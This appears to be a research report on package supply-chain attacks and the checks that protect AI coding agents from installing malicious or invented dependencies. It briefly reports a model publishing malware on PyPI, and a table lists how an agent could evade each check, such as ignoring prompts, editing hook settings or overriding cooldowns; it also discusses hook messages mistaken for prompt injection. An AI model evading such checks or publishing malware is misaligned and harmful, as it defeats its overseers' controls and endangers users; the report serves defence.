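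Both runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure because TanStack's tests caught a problem, but the attacker had already used the token by then. An alert for releases from failed runs would have flagged the packages within minutes, according to SLSA, but the standard provenance tools don't check whether a run succeeded. GitHub (2026) has since blocked much of this attack path. From June 2026, less trusted workflows cannot change the caches that other workflows use, and GitHub's standard tool for fetching code refuses outsiders' code by default in workflows started by the triggers that attackers most often exploit.

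Red Hat's case, three weeks after TanStack's, was easier to detect. On 1 June, an attacker with a maintainer's account published more than 30 malicious packages through a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches. Proulx (2026) reports in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that the provenance was valid and included the temporary branch's name, which nobody checked. npm's settings for a GitHub publisher have fields for the owner, repository, workflow file and, optionally, deployment environment, but not for the branch. A user who expected releases only from the main branch would have rejected the packages at the matching step. In September, Mascellino (2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

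An independent rebuild can catch some attacks that provenance misses. Someone else builds the package from the same public source on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code came from the cache, not the source, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the published file. The method works only for projects whose builds give identical results each time, and it won't reveal malicious code that is already in the source. Few companies could rebuild or fully verify every dependency themselves. Under SLSA, one trusted verifier can examine several kinds of evidence and publish a signed summary of its verdict for others to use. A harness could check such a summary quickly, but its user would then depend on the verifier's judgement.

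### The LiteLLM compromise

People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. According to the maintainers, an attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and another, 1.82.8, soon afterwards. Both contained code that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to a server unrelated to the project.

According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the attacker got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's automated pipeline ran without pinning it to a specific version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held LiteLLM's permanent publishing credentials, so a compromised version of Trivy running there could read them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, gave this as their understanding within days of the attack, while outside investigators were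 still at work. The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub untouched.

Sources disagree about how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were available on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026) cites an analysis of PyPI's public data by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That is roughly 800 downloads a minute by PyPI's figures and 1,000 by Hnyk's, so the disagreement is mainly about duration. PyPI's timeline probably deserves more weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine. A company checking its own machines should search the whole period that LiteLLM advises, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, rather than rely on any of these durations.

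PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, meaning they took the latest version instead of a fixed one. It based this on a comparison of the malicious downloads with the library's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute. The estimate therefore depends on the disputed timing, and Hnyk's figures would give about 60%. Hnyk also found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. An agent installing one of these packages could have received a malicious release without asking for LiteLLM.

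A lockfile would have protected most existing projects by keeping them on an older version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) were safe because the image also uses fixed versions of its dependencies. A checksum would not have protected a new installation, because PyPI listed the checksum of the malicious file. Blocking install scripts would probably not have helped either, because the malicious code was in one of LiteLLM's ordinary program files and, in version 1.82.8, also in a type of file that Python runs whenever it starts.

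Provenance could not have exposed the attack, because LiteLLM published with a stored token and its genuine releases had no attestations either. With trusted publishing, the attacker would have found no permanent PyPI token to steal. PyPI adds that attestations let users notice when a release did not come through the usual workflow. LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, which PyPI was still reviewing as a trusted publisher in June 2026, according to Larson's slides, so the project would have had to publish from another service to use trusted publishing. It has since adopted trusted publishing through GitHub. Trusted publishing might still have failed if the scanner had run in the same job as the release, where it could have taken a temporary token as TanStack's attacker did. LiteLLM's new pipeline therefore also separates scanning from publishing.

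The surest check would have been to compare the package with its source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* uses the incident to show what can happen when the two don't match. The malicious code was in the PyPI files but not on GitHub. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and found that all matched. If PyPI or an independent rebuilder had done the same for each new release, it could have caught both malicious versions without having seen the malware before.

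### The npm trusted publishing flaw

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. When a maintainer authorised a GitHub repository, npm stored the repository's name, in the form owner/repository. GitHub also gives each repository a number that stays the same if the name changes, and includes that number in the identity token, but npm didn't check it. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could create one with the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish to the maintainer's package.

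Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 others vulnerable to it. Together, those packages had over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each, so most were small. GitHub retires some names after an account is renamed or deleted, if people had copied the repository often enough, but Bloom says it counted only names that were free to claim. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

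According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only if the authorised repository had never published a version of the package. A maintainer who set up trusted publishing but never used it could therefore be worse off than one who hadn't set it up.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it on 9 June. GitHub last replied to Bloom on 8 July, and Bloom says six later messages went unanswered. In its 28 July account of recent security improvements, GitHub called removing permanent credentials the "number one thing" projects could do and recommended trusted publishing as the way to do it. The advice was sound, but GitHub had known for seven weeks that an unused setup could let a stranger publish.

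GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new authorisation now expires unless the maintainer publishes with it within two days, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub told Zorz that this "limits the risk" of trusting a name that changes owner. GitHub did not make clear in its statement whether npm had also tied older authorisations, already used for publishing, to permanent identities.

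Checksums and signatures would not have caught a hijacked release, and its provenance would have been valid. pnpm's rule against weaker evidence would probably have missed it too, because if the maintainer's earlier releases had no attestations, the attacker's release would have looked like an improvement. Checking the repository's name would have worked only for a user who knew the new name, because the attacker's repository had the old one. The dependable check is to compare the repository's permanent ID number in the provenance with that of the maintainer's real repository. npm should have done this before accepting the release, and could have done it far more easily than any user. A user who verified the attestation but was deceived by the reused name would have a good case that npm was at fault.

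Bloom also used data from dozens of organisations to estimate how many packages agents install. Its estimate is about 70 a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting the further dependencies those packages bring in (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom says it stopped one customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents encounter such packages, but not that this one was malicious. At 350 installs a month, nobody will look up repository numbers by hand, so a program has to do it.

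### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

There is little recent data on how many packages have provenance. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing*, a May 2026 blog post by a company that scores packages, examined the 27 most downloaded npm packages and found that about half did not use trusted publishing. The sample is very small and consists of unusually prominent projects. The result also doesn't directly show how many packages have attestations, because maintainers can create provenance on npm without trusted publishing, and some releases made with trusted publishing have no provenance. A company can get a more useful figure by counting how many of its own dependencies have attestations. If half have none, a rule that blocks every package without provenance will stop a lot of legitimate work, and people will soon turn it off. A rule that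 blocks a package only when a new release lacks the provenance earlier releases had would disrupt less work.

Package managers mostly leave the checking to the user. npm verifies provenance only when someone runs a separate command, and pnpm's stricter rule depends on a setting. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI advised developers who install packages to use lockfiles and wait a few days before installing new releases. It mentioned attestations only in its advice to maintainers.

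An agent that runs npm install gets the same checks as a person who types the command, so it will not verify provenance unless someone configures the harness or project to require it. Even the checking program that Bagmar and Saraf wrote does not look at provenance. Adding a signature check would be fairly simple. It would be harder to maintain a list of the repository, workflow and branch that each package should come from, and someone at the user's company or the agent vendor would have to be responsible for keeping it correct.

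## What package registries check and promise

A user has to verify packages one at a time. Nearly every install passes through a registry, so a check there could protect people and agents who haven't set up any checks themselves. But npm and PyPI mainly check whether a publisher has the right to use a name. Other people do most of the safety checking, usually after the code is published.

### Registering a name

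Anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and the first person to ask for a free name usually gets it. PyPI refuses disposable email addresses and has required publishers to use two-factor authentication since early 2024. These rules slow down anyone trying to create hundreds of accounts, but they don't establish who the publisher is or what they intend. The publisher can also be an AI model. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI.

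Both registries look for names that imitate existing ones. According to Aikido, npm rejects names too similar to those of existing packages. Aikido gives the example of crossenv, a 2017 imitation of the popular package cross-env. PyPI flags likely imitations when someone creates a project. These checks are less likely to catch names that models invent, because nearly half of the invented names in Spracklen's study were very unlike any real package's name, according to a summary by Socket, another security company.

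Maven Central, the main registry for Java, is stricter. Each package name includes a namespace, usually a web domain written backwards, that the publisher has to prove they control. If a model invents a library under a well-known company's namespace, an attacker can't register it. npm has an optional version called scopes. Only TanStack can publish names that begin with @tanstack/, but names without a scope are open to everyone.

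### Publishing a release

After registration, the registry has to keep other people from publishing under the owner's name. Two-factor authentication does not always prevent this. In July 2025, attackers sent PyPI maintainers to pypj.org, which relayed the real login page and captured their one-time codes. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) reports that four maintainers logged in and that the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the num2words package. A hardware security key would have stopped this attack because it works only with the genuine site.

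npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026. As GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* explains, an automated workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. Maintainers can also restrict trusted publishing so that a workflow can only add to the queue. With that restriction, the 84 malicious TanStack files would have waited for an approval that the attacker could not give.

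But staged publishing is optional, and a busy maintainer may approve releases out of habit, as users do with permission prompts. Staged publishing also doesn't help if the maintainer is the attacker. In 2018, a new maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, added a dependency that later carried malware aimed at a cryptocurrency wallet. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that users still saw the familiar name although different people now controlled the code.

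A change to npm's access tokens may do more good, because it will apply to everyone who uses them. Some tokens skip 2FA so that automated builds can publish. GitHub planned to stop these tokens from changing passwords, maintainers or trusted publishing settings in August 2026, and from publishing directly in about January 2027. After that, someone who stole such a token could read private packages and queue a release, but a person would have to approve it. Trusted publishing will still work without human approval unless the maintainer requires it.

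In July 2026, PyPI began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. A release can contain several files, such as builds for different versions of Python, and maintainers used to be able to add more files years later. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old version that people trusted. A project that specified that version but kept no checksums might have installed the new file.

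PyPI took two and a half years to start rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. According to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, the discussion began in January 2024 and stalled because some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. It resumed after the LiteLLM attack. The developers then checked the top 15,000 packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this gap, and registries rarely close a gap before someone exploits it. The rule doesn't stop an attacker from publishing a malicious new version, as LiteLLM's attacker did. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers have no standard way to check whether a release is closed to new files.

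### What npm 12 blocks on the user's machine

npm is also a program on the user's machine. Besides install scripts, version 12 blocks dependencies that come from Git repositories or from web addresses outside a registry, unless the user allows them.

The Git restriction closes a loophole that let attackers run code even when the user had turned install scripts off. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), a Git dependency could include a settings file that replaced the Git program with one the attacker chose, which would then run during installation. Packages from other web addresses pose a different problem, because npm's registry has never held them and can't withdraw them. Both restrictions also cover transitive dependencies, which the user may not know about.

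Version 12 still accepts packages from local files and folders by default, according to GitHub (2026). Because the new restrictions apply only to sources outside a registry, they probably wouldn't stop a project's settings from naming an attacker's server as the registry. Agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests were bad at noticing untrusted servers.

A default also protects only people whose software includes it. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, installed a malicious dependency 77 minutes after it was published. The project had a rule against installing anything less than seven days old, but Nesbitt reports that the project's version of pnpm was too old to support the rule and ignored it. An agent using an older npm would likewise lack version 12's defaults, and its user might never notice.

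Python has no equivalent default. pip, the standard installer, sometimes has to run a package's build code to learn what the package depends on.

### Finding and removing malware

PyPI depends largely on volunteers and outside companies to find malware. Security researchers scan new uploads and report their findings through a special channel, and any logged-in user can file a report from a project's page. An administrator who finds a report credible can quarantine the project. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), quarantine hides the project from installers and prevents its owner from changing it, but an administrator can lift the quarantine. Deleting a project is almost irreversible, and administrators often bar anyone from using the name again.

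PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one. That project contained deliberately unreadable code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed it. Wrongful quarantines therefore seem to have been rare, at least while a person made each decision. In the 2024 design, a quarantine covered the whole project rather than a single release. That suits projects created only to spread malware, but quarantining a popular project after a hijacked release would also have cut users off from its safe older versions.

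PyPI can now quarantine a project automatically when enough trusted researchers report it. In the first published example, this was slower than a human decision. PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx, another package hijacked in March 2026, after 3 hours and 42 minutes, while the human decision to quarantine LiteLLM came after 2 hours and 32 minutes. The telnyx quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, perhaps because the system needed more reports. Nobody reported LiteLLM for the first 1 hour and 19 minutes, so even an instant response to the first report would have left its users exposed for about half as long as they were.

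The table combines figures from PyPI (2025) and Larson.

| Measure | PyPI's figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | More than 130,000, or about 360 a day | 2025 |
| New projects | More than 900 a day | First half of 2026 |
| New files | More than 3.9 million, or about 10,700 a day | 2025 |
| Malware reports | More than 2,000 | 2025 |
| Malware reports | More than 2,800 | Between the PyCon US conferences of 2025 and 2026 |
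| Reports handled within 4 hours | 66% | 2025 |
| Reports handled within 24 hours | 92% | 2025 |
| Longest time to handle a report | 4 days | 2025 |

According to Hopper, one full-time employee and a handful of volunteer administrators handled all this in May 2026. In November, the Python Software Foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026) named a security team of three, who also look after Python itself. PyPI's malware had grown by 60% in a year. Anthropic paid for the new security developer post, so an agent vendor now voluntarily bears some of the cost of keeping the registry safe.

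These numbers rule out human review before publication. At five minutes per project, reviewing 900 new projects a day would take 75 hours of work daily, not counting new versions of existing projects. The response times are good for such a small team, but they are measured from the report rather than the upload, so they understate how long people could install the malware.

### Warning people who installed it

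Removing a package from a registry stops new installs but leaves the copies already on people's machines. People can download from PyPI without an account, so PyPI has no list of users to warn. After the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, it published an incident report and advisories that vulnerability scanners can read. A user who hadn't run a scanner or read the news could have missed both. An agent that installed the package and finished its task would have no reason to check it again.

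In November 2026, PyPI added a security tab to each project's page. According to PyPI (2026), the site now warns visitors when a release's provenance is incomplete or inconsistent, or has changed or disappeared since earlier releases. A warning about lost provenance would have caught only the later malicious releases in the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. The attacker published those with an old token and without attestations, but the first malicious releases came through the project's real workflow and had valid attestations.

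Only 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, so most projects have little provenance to lose. An agent that runs pip install also doesn't see the warnings, because they are on a web page it doesn't open. They will help a person investigating a suspicious package, but an agent's harness would have to look them up before the install.

### What the terms leave to the user

Both registries disclaim warranties in their terms of use, as free services usually do, so neither promises that a package is safe. Both keep broad powers to remove packages. PyPI's administrators can act against unreadable code even if it is harmless, and against empty projects that only hold a name. PyPI says it aims to remove malware faster but doesn't guarantee a response time, so a company that needs a guarantee has to buy it elsewhere.

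An outside audit of PyPI's own code, published in April 2026, reported 14 security problems, two of them serious. One allowed ordinary members of an organisation to invite new owners. PyPI fixed 12 of the 14 and explained why it accepted the other two. The audit is evidence about who can publish on PyPI, but not about the packages themselves.

### The inbox.ru campaign

A spam campaign in 2025 showed that open registration on PyPI let spammers create hundreds of accounts and projects. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations*, someone opened the first account on 9 June with an address from inbox.ru, a Russian email provider, and set up 2FA. Another 46 accounts followed in three hours on 11 June, and 207 more in four hours on 24 June. The accounts began publishing empty projects on 26 June, including 740 on 30 June.

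PyPI's administrators learned of the campaign on 8 July, when a user told them that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist. By then the accounts had created 1,497 projects, all between 26 June and 2 July. They added 28 more on 10 and 11 July, for a total of 1,525. PyPI removed the projects, disabled the accounts and banned new registrations from inbox.ru.

The projects contained no code, but PyPI suspected they were a rehearsal for a malware attack. It also thought the names might come from the commands that popular packages provide, which often differ from the packages' own names. A person or model working only from the command could easily pick the wrong package. PyPI didn't explain how a report about one nonexistent project led it to the rest, and there is no evidence that the spammer took the names from a model. A model's mistake seems to have exposed the campaign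 partly by luck.

Banning the provider was a crude response because it shut out honest users of inbox.ru, and spammers could switch to another provider. PyPI had also earlier blocked new registrations from Outlook addresses. In 2026 it began checking the reputation of individual addresses and allowed Outlook again.

### Should registries block invented names?

PyPI ended its account of the campaign by advising users to check any package name a model suggests. Some developers think the registry should do more. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on the Python forum, a developer said that they and a friend were claiming PyPI names beginning with "mcp-" before attackers could. MCP is a standard for connecting models to other software, and models can easily guess such names.

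One reply called invented package names "vibe coders’ responsibility", referring to people who let a model write their code and accept it unread. Another said that mass registration broke PyPI's policy and that the pair should ask the administrators to prohibit the names instead. The developer answered that large companies were spending millions to persuade less technical people to code this way, and that these newcomers deserved protection.

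It is fair to expect programmers to look up a package before running a command they copied from a chatbot. It is less fair to expect this of people who use agents, because they often never see the package's name. Even when beginners do look it up, this may not help them, because once an attacker has registered the name, the package exists and its page can look normal. Someone other than the user therefore has to provide part of the protection.

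PyPI can't block every name that models invent. Spracklen's study found 205,474, more than a fifth as many as the 912,665 packages that Nesbitt (2026) counted on PyPI in *package name prefixes*, and each new model may invent others. But Churilov lists only 104 names that all five tested models invented, and those would be the most useful to an attacker. PyPI already bars names after it removes malware, so its administrators could probably block those 104 in an afternoon.

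Blocking the names that models invent would hinder some honest publishers, because a developer might choose the same plausible name. According to Socket, 8.7% of the invented Python names in Spracklen's study were real npm packages. If PyPI blocked those names, the npm maintainers would have to ask permission to publish a Python version under the same name. PyPI handled more than 500 disputes and other requests about names in 2025, after a backlog that had reached nine months. It could handle the appeals if it blocked a hundred names, but blocking 200,000 might well bring the backlog back.

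Blocking a package name can also break old software. In *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, another forum discussion, a developer considered the name "ldap", which people often type when they want python-ldap. An earlier project had published releases under that name, and the developer feared that blocking it would delete those releases for anyone still using them. Administrators would have to check for such releases before blocking a name.

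Private registration, as the "mcp-" pair attempted, is worse than a block by the registry because it puts two volunteers in charge of a family of names. Every honest project that wants one of those names has to persuade them, and a critic on the forum pointed out that an attacker could try to persuade them too.

Python's packaging developers have also accepted a design that would let organisations reserve a prefix for package names. If the Django Software Foundation, which supports a popular web framework, reserved "django-", outsiders couldn't register new names with that prefix, including names a model had invented. The 17,450 existing packages with the prefix could continue, but Nesbitt estimates that the reservation would block about a thousand new ones a year, many of which would presumably be useful add-ons by volunteers. Reserving a prefix also requires an obvious owner, which "mcp-"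 doesn't have.

A short list of blocked names therefore seems worth having, and agent vendors should do most of the compiling. Larson told The Register (*LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*, 2025) that counting installs caused by invented names was probably impossible without more openness from model providers. A vendor can test its own model before release, collect the names it keeps inventing, and send them privately to the registries. If a vendor knows that its model keeps inventing a name and tells nobody, it has little ground to blame the registry when an attacker registers that name.

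## Checking a package before the agent can install it

Even with a good list of blocked names, registries would still offer packages that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous. The remaining checks fall to whoever sets up the agent, and they have to run before the install command does. They work best in this order:

1. Does the name exist in the registry that the project uses? If not, the agent should go back to what the task needs instead of guessing at similar names.
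2. Is the source allowed? This comes before any check on the version, because an untrusted server can supply false version numbers and dates. Attestation checks belong here too.
3. Does the version have a known vulnerability? A program can look this up in a public database such as OSV or the GitHub Advisory Database.
4. Is the release old enough? A cooldown is a rule against installing a release until it has been public for a set number of days.
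5. Does a person need to approve it? People are slow and get tired, so they should see only the cases that a program can't settle.

### Where to put the checks

Most of these checks can run in several places, some of which an agent can get around more easily than others.

| Place | What it covers | How an agent could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything the model can look up | Ignore the instruction |
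| Harness hook | The commands and file edits that the hook's author anticipated | Use a command or file format that the hook doesn't read, or edit the hook's settings |
| Package manager | Every package in the install, including transitive ones | Override the setting on the command line, or use another package manager |
| Company mirror | Every package requested from it | Download from the public registry, if the network allows it |
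| Build pipeline | The finished manifest and lockfile | Edit the pipeline's configuration, if it has permission |

A hook is a user's own program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each command. The model can't skip it. The pre-install check that Bagmar and Saraf tested was a hook.

Package manager settings cover transitive dependencies, which a hook that reads only the agent's command will miss. These settings are also easy to turn off. Bundler, the package manager for Ruby, has a cooldown setting, which people can turn off with `--cooldown 0` to install an urgent fix. An agent trying to get around a failed install could find the same option.

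A company mirror is a company's own server that holds copies of public packages and can refuse to supply any that fail a check. Checks there are the hardest for an agent to bypass, provided the network blocks every other source. A public Ruby server, gem.coop, already works a little like this. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), users who add "/cooldown" to its address don't receive packages less than 48 hours old, whatever their own settings are.

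A check in the build pipeline, like a pull-request review, can only keep a bad package out of production. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a person should approve any change an agent makes to the pipeline's configuration. Without that approval, an agent could remove the check and install the package in the same pull request.

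A company with several teams should probably start with a package mirror. A developer working alone can get much of the same protection from a hook and the package manager's settings, as long as the agent can't edit either.

### YUL and outdated versions

YUL, which Sharma and colleagues published in November 2026, is a hook that reads manifests as well as commands. When the agent tries to write a manifest, YUL looks up each dependency's latest stable release in the registry before the text reaches the disk. It blocks the edit if the manifest contains an exact version older than the latest, a range that excludes the latest, or a name that the registry doesn't have. For example, it would reject numpy 1.26.4 when 2.5.4 is available. The agent receives a message naming the version to use and tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt too.

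The test had 60 tasks, ten in each of six ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature that one of the ecosystem's most downloaded packages could provide, but didn't name the package. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs. The researchers left out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, often because it wrote the feature itself. The table shows how often the agents chose an outdated version when they worked without YUL.

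| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals depend heavily on GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated workflows. They have no install command, so both agents typed version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a step whose latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. The rates were zero in npm and PyPI because the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release. On Maven, Opus looked up versions in the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

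An outdated version also isn't necessarily vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues didn't count how many of the old versions had known flaws. The 2.46% that Singla and colleagues found for agents' choices is a better guide to that, although it comes from different tasks and models.

The agents chose some of the old versions deliberately. For a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, both agents usually chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21 because later releases wouldn't work there. DeepSeek found this out by trying older and older releases until one built. Both agents also chose an old version of a Go library because newer ones needed a newer Go than the machine had. DeepSeek had a weaker reason for avoiding the latest MySQL connector, choosing an older one "for predictability" after the project changed its numbering scheme.

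With YUL installed, the agents again started with an outdated version in 42 Opus runs and 54 DeepSeek runs, and ended on the latest release in 39 (93%) and 52 (96%) of them, respectively. These figures count every move to the latest release as a success, even if the agent had a good reason for choosing an older one. Only one of the five failures came from a deliberate compatibility choice, so YUL probably overrode several other such choices. A better hook would let the agent keep an older version if it gave a reason and the version had no known vulnerability.

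Two more failures were Opus runs that declared a Rust package in a part of the manifest that YUL doesn't read. In the last two, DeepSeek rejected YUL's message. The suggested versions were not in its training data, and in 11 runs it flagged the message as a possible prompt injection (hostile text planted to steer a model). In one run it treated version 7 of a GitHub action as nonexistent. Opus never flagged the message as a possible injection. Claude Code has built-in instructions to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed YUL's message on as an unexplained error. It was reasonable for DeepSeek to flag the message, since an attacker could write much the same thing. The harness has to identify the hook's messages in a way that text from a web page or file can't imitate.

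### When the latest release is the dangerous one

YUL doesn't check how old a release is. Microsoft (2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of more than 140 packages from Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Each malicious version was tagged "latest". If an agent had then asked for the previous, safe version of a package, YUL would have blocked it and recommended the malicious one.

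Hijacked releases like these are rarer than fake packages but can reach far more people. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were compromised legitimate packages, but these accounted for more than 99% of the downloads. The download counts were monthly figures for whole packages, so they measure a package's popularity, not how many people received the malicious version. Even so, a check that stops only fake packages would fail to prevent most of the potential harm.

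A cooldown works because people usually notice such attacks quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages were public for about two hours in a September 2025 attack. Together, those packages had more than two billion weekly downloads. Datadog Security Labs reports that an attack on Axios, another popular package, lasted roughly three hours, and one called s1ngularity lasted roughly four. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

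These are mostly famous attacks on popular packages, which many people watch. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on attackers who had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. The campaign lasted three years, which suggests that some of its packages would have outlasted any practical cooldown. GitHub also concedes that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor or a maintainer who sabotages their own package.

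Few projects chose to delay updating to new releases before their tools did so by default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's update bot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of 1,462 had at some point set this delay, called a cooldown, most often to seven days. At least 43 did so after an automated checker warned them about their configuration. None of the 135 had abandoned it completely, so the delay seems to have been tolerable. In July, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day cooldown for everyone who hadn't set their own.

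Dependabot's cooldown applies only to its own pull requests, so it doesn't affect an agent that runs `npm install`. The package manager needs its own cooldown setting. npm, pnpm, Yarn, pip, uv and Poetry all have one, and pnpm 11 waits one day by default, according to Socket (2026). At its last update, *Package managers need to cool down* listed only a proposal for Go and had found no discussion of the idea for Maven.

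Combining YUL with npm's cooldown could leave an agent unable to install any release of a package, because YUL would reject the older release and npm the newer one. A single rule avoids this by selecting the newest release that has passed the cooldown and has no known vulnerability. Such a release usually exists. The difficult case is a vulnerability whose only fix is still in its cooldown.

### How long to wait

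A simple model shows how to weigh the two risks. Let p be the chance that a new release is malicious, T the average number of days before someone detects it, and r the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw in the old version. Suppose that people eventually detect 80% of malicious releases and that the other 20% stay hidden for much longer than any cooldown. If both kinds of incident cost the same, the expected loss from waiting d days is

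L(d) = p × (0.2 + 0.8e^(−d/T)) + r × d

The first term falls as people find malicious releases, and the second rises with every day on the old version. The best wait is the point at which one more hour adds as much risk as it removes:

d = T × ln(0.8p / (rT))

If this comes out negative, the best wait is zero.

The numbers are invented for illustration, although the 80% matches Woodruff's eight attacks out of ten. Here p is 100 per million and T is one day. The table shows the expected incidents per million updates for three values of r, also per million. These values of r represent an old version with no known flaw, one with a known flaw that is hard to exploit, and one with a flaw that attackers are already using.

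| Days waited | No known flaw (r = 1) | Minor flaw (r = 10) | Flaw under attack (r = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 59 | 1,049 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 3,024 |
| 7 | 27 | 90 | 7,020 |
| 14 | 34 | 160 | 14,020 |
| 21 | 41 | 230 | 21,020 |

For a routine update, the best wait is 4.4 days, which results in about 25 incidents. Waiting three or seven days is almost as good, so a team needn't spend long choosing between them. For an update that fixes a minor flaw, the best wait is 2.1 days, and waiting seven days is hardly better than not waiting at all. For an update that fixes a flaw already under attack, waiting even one day is a serious mistake.

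A security fix should skip the wait entirely when r is at least 0.8p/T, which here is 80 in a million per day, or about 3% a year. For a flaw in a service that anyone on the internet can reach, r might well be higher than that. Nobody knows r precisely, but a team can estimate it from rough signs, such as whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw and whether the program runs the faulty code at all. The value of r may also be rising. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson write in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that language models now find vulnerabilities faster than any human team could, and attackers can use those models too.

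The result also depends on both incidents costing the same. If a malicious package would cost ten times as much as an exploited flaw, perhaps because it could steal every credential on a developer's machine, the best routine wait rises to 6.7 days and the threshold for skipping it rises to 800 in a million per day. If the agent installs packages where there is nothing to steal, and this cuts the cost of a malicious package to a tenth, the best routine wait falls to 2.1 days.

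*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that cooldowns work only because other people install first and get hacked. This is partly right, because if everyone waited, attacks that only victims notice would take longer to discover. In the model, doubling T to two days raises the best routine wait to 7.4 days. But security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims, and a cooldown gives them time to do it. The objection would be decisive only if victims found most of the malware, and the long-standing scanning of new uploads on PyPI suggests that they don't.

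### Deciding what counts as a security fix

An attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix, and an agent may believe it. The exemption from the cooldown should therefore depend on an advisory in a public database that lists the vulnerable versions, not on the release notes or the agent's judgement. If several releases fix the flaw, the agent should install one that has already passed the cooldown, or, if none has, the exact version the advisory lists as fixed.

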